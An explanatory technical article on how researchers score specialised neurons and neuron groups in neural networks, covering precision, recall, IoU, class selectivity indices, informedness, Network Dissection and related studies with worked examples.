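# Automatic measures of specialised neurons and neuron groups in neural networks

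## What a specialised neuron is and why inspection by hand was not enough

A neural network is a program made of many simple calculating units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths it learns in training. After training, some neurons give high values mainly for one kind of input, such as photographs of dogs or French text. Researchers call these neurons specialised, or selective, and study them to understand how the whole network works. At first, researchers found them by inspecting neurons by hand. By 2017 some had begun to automate the search, and many scores now grade neurons and groups of neurons without a person inspecting each one.

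A small image classifier might sort photographs into ten classes, including dogs, cats and cars. A neuron in one layer multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Its output, called its activation, is this sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, or max(0, w·x + b). Most layers in such a classifier are convolutional, which means that the same weights slide across the whole picture and produce a grid of activations, called a channel, with one activation for each position. To get a single number per photograph, researchers have to reduce this grid. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) averages over all positions, while *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) takes the highest value. A small dog in one corner may barely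 change the average but still produce a high maximum.

A "unit" is any part of a network that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, a channel or a weighted combination of neurons.

Researchers record a unit's activations on a set of inputs called the probing dataset, and their conclusions about the unit depend on what that dataset contains. If it has no wolves, they won't discover that the "dog" channel also responds to wolves. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) write that language model researchers turned away from single neurons partly because a neuron's explanation could change with the dataset.

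### Judging by eye

The simplest way to find out what channel 17 of the classifier does is to sort the probing dataset by the channel's activation and look at the top. If the first nine photographs all show dogs, one calls it a dog channel. These photographs are its maximally exciting images. (Some papers use that term for synthetic images; below it always means images from a dataset.)

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a unit, rather than searching for an existing one. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. The advantage is that the image shows what causes the activation. A photograph of a dog may also contain grass and a collar, and any of these could be what activates the unit, whereas everything in an optimised image is there because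 it raised the activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), still the best-known defence of studying networks one neuron at a time, makes this point.

They also used evidence beyond pictures. In InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, they found a family of units that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation, and tested in seven ways whether these units were curve detectors. Both the optimised images and the maximally exciting images showed curves. Artificial drawings of curves excited the units only near the expected angle, and when the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit stopped responding as its neighbour in the family started. The other three tests concerned the circuit, meaning the units and the connecting weights that together carry out some function. The weights feeding a curve detector were arranged along a curve, and the later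 units that took input from it detected circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers used their understanding of the algorithm to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

That is strong evidence, and even so Olah and colleagues allow that the units might also respond to some rare second kind of image.

### Where the eye fell short

Running seven tests on each unit takes a lot of work. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, and InceptionV1 is tiny by today's standards. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 language models has about 1.3 million neurons, going by the counts in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

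Evidence that is easier to gather, such as feature visualisation, is not always sound either. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a small circuit into InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a feature visualisation being generated, and routes the two differently. This lowered classification accuracy on photographs only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, yet it let the researchers make the units' visualisations show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. An ordinary network would not be expected to contain such a circuit, but the researchers also found that feature visualisations travel through unmanipulated networks largely along different paths from natural images. A picture that activates a unit through an unusual path is weak evidence about how the unit responds to photographs.

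Researchers also choose which units and images to show. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspection by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not, and that it can work as a Rorschach test in which researchers see what they already believed. A striking picture makes it easy to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron, that the neuron has a well-defined function, and that the neuron is typical of the network, but the picture alone doesn't establish any of these.

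Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image models. They showed people images that excited a unit strongly and images that excited it weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. With maximally exciting images as examples, people got about 80 per cent right in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With feature visualisations, they did worse in every model. The 80 per cent figure overstates how well people could predict a unit's responses, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the range. When the researchers used less extreme ones, performance fell sharply. A unit's top images may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds to other images.

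This is a much better experiment than having one researcher inspect units by eye, but it is expensive. Klindt and colleagues put its cost at $12,000, or about $16 for each of the 767 units. At that rate, testing every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost around $20 million.

People also disagree about what counts as one meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), the median neuron in a small language model scored 0 out of 14 on the rating scale, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project of the same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main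 job. Newer models and better tools account for some of that gap, and some of it depends on how broadly one job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and the steam engines of the period, which could be counted as one job or three, and acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold.

### Counting instead of looking

Counting at least requires the researcher to define when a photograph "strongly excites" a channel. Suppose the probing dataset for the small classifier has 1,000 photographs, 50 of which contain a dog, and a photograph "strongly excites" channel 17 if it produces one of the channel's 40 highest activations.

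| | Dog in the photograph | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly excites channel 17 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Does not | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of the strongly exciting photographs that contain a dog, is 30/40 = 0.75. Recall, the share of the dog photographs that strongly excite the channel, is 30/50 = 0.60. Intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard overlap, is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one, which is 30/(30 + 10 + 20) = 0.50.

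All three measures ignore the 940 photographs in the remaining cell because counting them would inflate the scores. Plain accuracy does count them, and it would give channel 17 a score of 97 per cent and a channel that never fired a score of 95 per cent.

The table also shows how little inspection by hand measured. Nine top photographs that all show dogs give a precision of 1 at a very strict cut-off, but recall is only 9/50, or 0.18, which nobody could tell from the nine pictures. A score means little without its cut-off, because moving the cut-off can change the score greatly. If the top 100 photographs include 45 of the 50 dogs, recall rises to 0.90, precision drops to 0.45 and IoU is 0.43.

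Papers disagree about which measure is precision and which is recall, depending on what they treat as the prediction. If the channel is treated as a dog detector, precision is the fraction of its detections that are correct, or 30/40. If the word "dog" is treated as a prediction of when the channel will fire, precision is the fraction of those predictions that come true, or 30/50. From here on, precision is the fraction of inputs exciting the unit that contain the concept, and recall is the fraction of inputs containing the concept that excite the unit, whatever terms the original paper used.

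Automatic measures do not solve every problem of inspection by hand. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several automatic methods give plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics produced signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Researchers therefore need to compare a score with a baseline, such as the score of an untrained network or of neurons picked at random.

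### Switching units off

Precision, recall and IoU all describe a correlation between a unit and a concept. To learn whether the classifier uses channel 17, researchers ablate it, which some papers call lesioning. They set the channel's activation to zero or to its average, then run the test photographs again. If accuracy on dogs drops from 90 to 70 per cent and accuracy on the other classes holds steady, the classifier was relying on the channel to recognise dogs.

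If ablating a dog channel changes nothing, the channel may be useless, or another dog channel may be doing the same job. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that ablation removes a unit from a network that trained with the unit in place, so it cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place.

### Units with several meanings

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared feature but found none, as images optimised to activate the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets. Polysemantic neurons like this one score poorly on any measure of a single concept. They also make circuits hard to trace, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could have 25 different meanings.

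The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. For an input x, the activations of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, f(x), which is a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a list of n weights, u, and its activation for x is the weighted sum f(x)·u. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.

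A layer with only two channels can represent three things by giving each its own direction, such as (1, 0) for cars, (0, 1) for horses and (0.71, 0.71) for cats. The first channel then looks polysemantic because it fires for both cars and cats. The directions also interfere, so a photograph of only a cat, with activations (0.71, 0.71), gives a large false reading of 0.71 along the car direction. Interference can be much smaller in larger layers. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular, and these produce only small false readings. The arrangement works as long as the overlapping features seldom occur together.

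If networks store things this way, scoring neurons one by one will miss most of what is there, so it is natural to score directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions from the first network's activations and is trained to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Each direction, or feature, gives one number per input and so counts as a unit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes how Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater who was not told which were features and which were neurons found the features far easier to interpret. Features can also be built from groups of neurons that fire together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) does this, and its features steer the output of language models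 better than sparse autoencoder features do.

In 2026 researchers challenged the argument for moving away from neurons as the unit of analysis, and one of them, Cammarata, had helped make it. *Zoom In* had introduced superposition with a single circuit, in which a clean car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Olah, now proposes as a working hypothesis that this was a misreading, because no later neuron decodes the combination and he never saw a second example. The evidence from language models is firmer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributes two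 unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. One of their neurons fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated as inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John".

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step in the expert layers of one language model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They grant that some neurons are polysemantic. In reply, inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000.

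I don't think this dispute removes the need to score groups.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons at once, so inspecting neurons one at a time may not be enough even if people can interpret every neuron.

One number is not enough to describe any kind of unit. Bocini scored ten channels of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. He had picked them for high selectivity, so unsurprisingly their selectivity scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish them. They did differ when he added measures of causal effect, of stability when the images were distorted, and of whether people recognised the concept.

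The scores in use measure different things, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on another. Maximally exciting images suggest what a unit or group responds to, and a score for the match between a unit and a concept tests that suggestion. Precision and recall help show how cleanly it responds. Channel 17 does only moderately well on this, since a quarter of its strongest activations are for photographs without dogs. Researchers have to intervene in the network to find out whether it needs the unit or group, because the table of counts cannot show this.

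## Scoring a unit's preference for one class

The simplest way to grade channel 17's preference for dogs is to compare its average activation on dogs with its average on everything else. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, turned this comparison into a class selectivity index, modelled on indices that neuroscientists use for brain cells. Let a be the unit's mean activation on its preferred class, meaning the class with the highest mean, and b its mean activation on all the other classes. The index is

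(a − b) / (a + b)

If channel 17 averages 6 on dogs and 1 on the rest, its index is 5/7, or 0.71. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Some papers call the index CCMAS, for class-conditional mean activation selectivity. The index differs little between units with strong preferences. A unit that responds twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the rest scores 0.33, while one that responds ten times as strongly scores 0.82 and one that responds 19 times as strongly scores 0.90.

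Because the index uses only averages, it can be badly wrong about individual photographs. A channel that fired for only one of the 50 dogs and for nothing else would score a perfect 1. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit can also get a low index despite carrying a little information about every class, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which uses the same index, repeats the warning. Morcos and colleagues therefore also ran their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Batch normalisation, a common training step that rescales activations, lowered the channels' selectivity but raised their mutual information.

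The formula also assumes that activations are never negative, which is not true of many newer networks. A unit averaging 2 on its preferred class and −1 on the rest would score 3, although the maximum is meant to be 1. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this for CLIP by using absolute values in the denominator. It also compares the preferred class with the average over all classes, including the preferred one. This lowers channel 17's score from 0.71 to 0.60 if each of the other nine classes averages 1, because the average over all ten is 1.5. With absolute values, however, any unit with a positive mean on its best class and a negative mean overall scores almost exactly 1, even if the two means are 0.01 and −0.01.

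### The sixty most exciting images

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) had already used the name "class selectivity index" for a different score. That score is based on the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most, with each image weighted by its relative activation. This is closer to what people do when they look at a unit's top images.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid people to score units. They studied two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and offices. For each unit, workers saw the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions responsible. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit. The unit's precision is the share that did fit, so 45 out of 60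 gives 0.75. One unit in the scene network scored 0.84 for lamps, and another scored 0.60 for dinner tables. The researchers kept units above 0.75, about 60 per cent of each layer, and 0.75 became the cut-off for calling a unit an "object detector".

Using a fixed number of top images makes scores hard to compare between classes of different sizes. With only 50 dogs in the probing dataset, no channel could score above 50/60, or 0.83. If 36 of channel 17's top 60 photographs show dogs, it scores 0.60 and fails. In a dataset with 1,200 dogs, a channel could score 1 with only 5 per cent of them in its top 60.

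Zhou and colleagues looked beyond the top 60 by calculating average precision for some of the objects their units detected. Average precision summarises precision across cut-offs from strict to loose. It was 81 per cent for beds but only 23 per cent for fireplaces.

### Counting the misses

The strictest standard is localist selectivity, which requires every image of the class to excite the unit more than any other image does. Researchers often call such a unit a grandmother cell, after the hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Almost no unit meets this standard, so a graded version is more useful. Recall at perfect precision is the share of the class's images that excite the unit more than any image from another class does, so a localist unit scores 1. If channel 17's nine most exciting photographs show dogs and the tenth shows a cat, it scores 9/50, or 0.18.

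Informedness allows for some errors. It equals recall plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of photographs without a dog that fall below the cut-off. When the cut-off admits 40 photographs, channel 17 has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 940/950, or 0.99, so its informedness is 0.59. At the looser cut-off of 100 photographs, recall is 0.90 and specificity is 895/950, or 0.94, so informedness rises to 0.84 even though precision falls. Researchers usually try every cut-off and report the highest informedness.

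Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, recommends informedness because precision and recall are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. A unit that fires at random for 30 per cent of photographs has a recall of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.70, so its informedness is 0. Its precision equals the share of dog photographs in the dataset, which could be 0.05 in one dataset and 0.50 in another.

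### Comparing the scores on AlexNet

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied all of these scores to the same units. They used AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. From about 1.3 million photographs, they kept the 721,536 that AlexNet classified correctly, which if anything makes the units look more selective. They then randomly sampled units from the last three hidden layers, taking 233 from conv5, a convolutional layer, and 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, where each neuron receives input from the whole layer below.

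None of the 5,210 units was localist. The other scores gave very different results. In fc7, 1,487 units, or two thirds of the sample, had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Gale and colleagues measured precision as the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that came from one ImageNet class, rather than asking people to name a theme. The best recall at perfect precision anywhere in the network was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that responds to Monarch butterflies and has a precision of 0.97 and a class selectivity index of 0.9.

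A second butterfly unit, fc6.1199, scores well on some measures and poorly on others. Its mean activation on Monarch butterflies is 39.2. Its index of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 on everything else, since (39.2 − 1.6)/(39.2 + 1.6) = 0.92. Of the 60 images that excite it most, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 are under 5 per cent of the dataset's 1,241 Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs leave the unit at zero. Strong activation is therefore very good evidence that an image shows a Monarch, even though the unit does not respond strongly to every Monarch.

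| Score | Channel 17 (invented) | Unit fc6.1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Precision of the top 60 images | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.18 | at most 0.05 |
| Maximum informedness | at least 0.84 | 0.82 |

fc6.1199 is much the better detector according to the first two rows, but slightly worse according to the last two. Much of the disagreement arises because the unit is inactive on about 83 per cent of all the images, which lowers its average on other classes and raises its index. The dataset is also so large that 60 images are a very small sample of each class.

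### What people saw in the units

The same researchers ran a human study with feature visualisations. For each unit, a second network generated 100 realistic-looking images that strongly activated the unit, and the researchers arranged them in a panel. This gave 3,299 panels: 256 for conv5, 2,048 for fc6 and 995 for the output layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class. Five or six people looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

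At least 80 per cent of viewers saw a common object in the images for only 4.3 per cent of hidden units in conv5 and 3.1 per cent in fc6, compared with 59.3 per cent of units in the output layer. When viewers did agree on an object in a hidden unit's images, it matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most in only 34 per cent of cases in conv5 and 23 per cent in fc6. It matched the class with the highest selectivity index in none of the conv5 cases and 19 per cent of the fc6 cases. For example, viewers saw dogs in the images for conv5 unit 183. The photograph that activated this unit most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

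The output layer provides a check on the study, because each of its units was trained to detect a single class. About 40 per cent of them still failed the test, so the figures for hidden units are probably too low. Those figures also exclude units that respond consistently to a colour, shape or texture, because people were told to answer "no" for those.

### Are there really no object detectors?

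Gale and colleagues conclude that image classifiers of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, partly because the units had high false-alarm rates. At the cut-off that gave the highest informedness, every unit had a false-alarm rate of at least 0.96, and the rate for fc6.1199 was above 0.99. Unit 3290, another butterfly unit, had the highest informedness in the study, 0.91, but its false-alarm rate was also above 0.99.

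The reported false-alarm rates are the share of images above the cut-off that are not butterflies, which is one minus precision. The paper's methods section instead defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-butterfly images that are above the cut-off, so a reader could easily take the numbers to mean that the units fire for nearly every photograph.

These two quantities differ greatly when the class is rare, and only about one image in 580 is a Monarch. Suppose a unit fires for every Monarch and for 10 per cent of the other 720,295 images. It produces about 72,000 false alarms and 1,241 hits, so 98 per cent of the images above its cut-off are not Monarchs. If there were equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, that figure would be only 9 per cent. Doctors meet the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* simulates 500,000 tables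 of test results and finds that a disease's prevalence affects how far a positive result can be trusted but does not change the test's sensitivity (its recall) or specificity.

For unit 3290, "above 0.99" looks slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 means the false-positive rate is at most 0.09, or about 65,000 images, so the share of wrong images can be at most about 98 per cent.

The choice of cut-off inflates the figure further. Each extra butterfly above the cut-off adds 1/1,241 to informedness, while each extra false alarm subtracts only 1/720,295. Maximising informedness therefore means accepting up to 580 false alarms to gain one butterfly, which few people building a butterfly detector would do. In medicine, where informedness is called Youden's index, *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) similarly objects that the relative weight of the two errors depends on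 how common the disease is, not on how serious anyone thinks the errors are.

The rarity of Monarchs does not explain why the unit misses so many of them. No cut-off above zero can recover the 72 Monarchs that leave fc6.1199 inactive, and at a cut-off strict enough that nearly every image the unit selects is a Monarch, it finds one Monarch in 20. Recall at perfect precision is a harsh test, since a single mislabelled photograph among 720,000 could ruin a unit's score. But Gale and colleagues also measured recall at 95 per cent precision, which allows a few errors, and got similar results.

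They suggest it is reasonable to expect a detector to have some cut-off that gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs, the second condition requires a false-positive rate below about 0.17 per cent. fc6.1199 fails the first condition at the strict cut-off and the second at the loose one. Any cut-off that satisfies both must lie between these two, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether one exists.

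A bigger problem with the conclusion is that most of the tests were for ImageNet's own classes. Zhou and colleagues let people name any theme, and found 15 dog detectors among the 256 units in the last convolutional stage of their object network. ImageNet has more than 100 classes for dog breeds. A unit that responded equally to all of them would detect dogs well, but no single breed would fill its top 60 images.

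Gale and colleagues also checked one broader category, buses, which covers three ImageNet classes. They took three units from newer networks. Another method, based on marking where a concept appears in an image, had ranked these units as the best bus detectors. Buses made up 0, 27 and 53 per cent of the units' top 60 images. The third unit averaged 157.6 on buses and 15.2 on other images, for an index of 0.82, but its precision was well below the 0.75 cut-off. This weakens the objection about broad categories, though three units for one category are too few to rule it out.

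The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that no single unit sampled from AlexNet's upper hidden layers cleanly picks out one ImageNet class. The paper describes the features of such units as "weakly correlated" with an object category, which understates the correlation for fc6.1199. About 94 per cent of Monarch images excite the unit at least a little, compared with roughly 17 per cent of other images. The next layer receives the activation value itself, along with those of 4,095 other units, and no one unit has to work as a detector with a cut-off. Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" is a question of terminology.

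### Class scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the class selectivity index, and still find that it gives different results from other scores. *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compared four scores for face preference in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was the class selectivity index, with a cut-off of 0.3, which corresponds to responding about twice as strongly to faces as to objects. Another was d-prime, the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of the activations, with a cut-off of 0.65. The other two were statistical significance tests.

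The index picked out up to 20 per cent of individual units as face-selective, while none of the other scores picked out more than 3 per cent. One likely reason is that the index doesn't account for how much a unit's activations vary. A unit that averages 2 on faces and 1 on other images has an index of 0.33, which is high enough to count as face-selective, but if its activations have a standard deviation of 4, its d-prime is only 0.25, which is too low. When Lado and Dobs scored whole channels instead of single positions within them, however, d-prime picked out the most, up to 35 per cent. They also cite earlier work that found category-selective units even in untrained networks, so these counts also need a baseline.

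Researchers using the same selectivity score can either count the selective units or measure how selective they are. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) compared CLIP, which learns from images and captions, with a similar network trained on images alone. CLIP had a larger proportion of category-selective neurons, but they were less selective, so whether learning from captions made the network more specialised depends on the measure.

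D-prime and similar scores are now common outside image classification. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a d-prime of 1.39 for a group of 622 units that respond more to English sentences than to lists of made-up words. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looks for emotion-related neurons in a model that handles both images and text. It ranks the neurons in four ways and combines the rankings. One ranking uses Cohen's d, which is calculated much like d-prime, to compare an emotion with neutral inputs. Another measures how far a neuron's mean for that emotion is from its mean over all inputs.

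A third ranking uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It divides the whole range of activations into bins and measures how well each bin identifies the class. With two equally common classes, a bin split 50:50 between them removes no uncertainty, while a bin split 90:10 removes about 53 per cent. This can reveal a neuron whose average activation barely differs between classes but whose pattern of activations does. Combining the rankings favours neurons that do well on several scores, but it can't show that any of the scores measures the right thing.

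*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) compares each neuron with all the others. Knauer and Rodner studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital emergency department records, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by mutual information and converted the rank into a "surprisal", which is minus the natural logarithm of the share of neurons that did at least as well. The top neuron gets −log(1/2,304), or 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes.

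The highest selectivity they found was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Its surprisal of 6.13 means it ranked fifth of the 2,304 neurons for that code. Another neuron ranked first for transport accidents but had a selectivity of only 0.30, because it also ranked high for other codes. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found no grandmother cells. Even the 0.73 should be interpreted with care, since selectivity tends to rise when the list of codes is shorter. Ranks also don't show absolute strength, because some neuron always comes first for a code, even if none carries much information about it. *ConceptTracer* (2026) offers an interactive tool for exploring neurons with similar information-theoretic saliency and selectivity scores.

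The search for grandmother cells has had more success in language models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one person or place, such as Barack Obama or Paris. They first expressed each activation as the number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's usual level on 399 generic prompts. They then gave the model varied prompts about the same entity and scored each neuron by squaring its mean across those prompts and dividing the result by its standard deviation. A neuron with a mean of 10 scores 50 if its standard deviation is 2, and 20 if its standard deviation is 5. The top neuron for each entity became a candidate "entity cell".

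This score rewards a strong and steady response but doesn't compare it with responses to other entities. A neuron that responded equally to every American president could score as highly for Obama as one that responded to Obama alone. Yona and colleagues therefore used an intervention to make that comparison. They reversed the sign of each candidate neuron's activation and checked whether Qwen2.5-7B lost facts about the matched entity in particular. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed.

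## Scoring the match between a unit and a concept or description

Scores based on class labels can only show whether a unit responds to the labelled classes. If channel 17 responds to fur or floppy ears, a dataset that labels each photograph "dog", "cat" or "car" won't reveal it. Other scores compare a unit with a much wider range of concepts. The early ones needed images on which people had marked where each concept appears, while most newer ones measure how well a description in ordinary English fits the unit.

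### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored channels on how well their activations mark out a concept within an image. They needed images with labelled pixels, so they merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for scenes and textures apply to the whole image.

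"Network Dissection" ran every Broden image through the network and recorded each channel's grid of activations. For each channel, it found the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the activations exceed, enlarged each grid to the size of its image, and marked the pixels above the threshold. It then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) between the marked pixels and the pixels with each label, adding up the pixels over the whole dataset. The channel got the label with the highest IoU and counted as a detector if that IoU was above 0.04.

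Suppose the 1,000 photographs used to probe channel 17 have 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million in total. The threshold selects about 0.5 per cent of them, which is 50,000 pixels. If each of the 50 dogs covers 3,000 pixels, the dogs cover 150,000. If 30,000 of the selected pixels fall on dogs, the IoU is

30,000 / (50,000 + 150,000 − 30,000) = 0.18

and channel 17 easily qualifies as a dog detector.

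A score of 0.18 is better than it sounds, because the highest possible IoU here is 0.33. The threshold selects 50,000 pixels and dogs cover 150,000, so the IoU would be only 50,000/150,000 even if every selected pixel fell on a dog. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues display detectors with IoUs of 0.142 for houses and 0.293 for trains. The maximum is even lower for very common concepts. A colour that covers more than 12.5 per cent of all pixels can't reach 0.04, since 0.005/0.125 = 0.04.

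But 0.04 is still a low cut-off. Channel 17 would reach it, and so count as a dog detector, with only about 7,700 of its 50,000 selected pixels on dogs. That is ten times what chance would give, but 85 per cent of the selected pixels would be on something else, and the channel would miss 95 per cent of the dog pixels. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked against each other. The cut-off therefore matters more for working out what a particular unit does than for comparing networks.

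Network Dissection checked its labels by showing people the 15 image patches that most activated each unit and asking whether a label described most of them. The test used units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and included only those that people had been able to interpret. It also covered labels written by people.

| Layer, lowest to highest | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
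| Units people could interpret | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human labels accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The 71 per cent for conv5 is a share of the 194 interpretable units, or roughly 138 of the layer's 256 units. The longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks the results down by type of concept. In conv5, people accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for object units but only 39 per cent for texture units. All of these figures come from each unit's top-activating images, so they give little indication of how many instances of a concept a unit misses.

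Bau and colleagues also tested whether the matches depended on individual units. They randomly rotated the activation space of conv5, which turned each unit into a mixture of all the old ones without losing any information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. It should have stayed about the same if any direction were as likely to match a concept as a single unit is.

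The main weakness of Network Dissection is its fixed list of concepts, which comes from the Broden dataset. A unit that responds perfectly to something missing from that list gets a low score or a misleading label. For example, people labelled one unit "windows", while Network Dissection gave it the texture label "chequered".

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the hand-labelled pixels with the output of a segmentation model, a program trained to mark objects in images. They could then use unlabelled photographs, but only with the 1,825 concepts the program could mark. They applied the method to VGG-16, another image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit learned to respond to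 aeroplanes, although the network was trained with labels for scenes, such as "runway" and "hangar", and none for objects.

The aeroplane unit has an IoU of 0.09, but a single threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this equals an informedness of 0.71. IoU is a stricter test because it measures how closely the unit's strongest activations, which lie on a coarse grid, match the aeroplane's outline.

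However, balanced accuracy, like informedness, penalises false alarms only lightly when a class is rare, so a unit can score well despite many of them. Gale and colleagues' objection to calling such units detectors, which they illustrated with buses, applies here too.

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Some units respond to a mixture of concepts that no single label covers. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. They started with the ten best single concepts, extended each with one more concept, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated this up to a maximum length.

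For example, suppose wolves cover another 20,000 pixels in channel 17's photographs, and 15,000 of the channel's selected pixels fall on them. The formula "dog OR wolf" then has an IoU of 45,000/(50,000 + 170,000 − 45,000), or 0.26, compared with 0.18 for "dog".

In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average best IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 as the formula grew to include concepts such as baseball fields and tennis courts.

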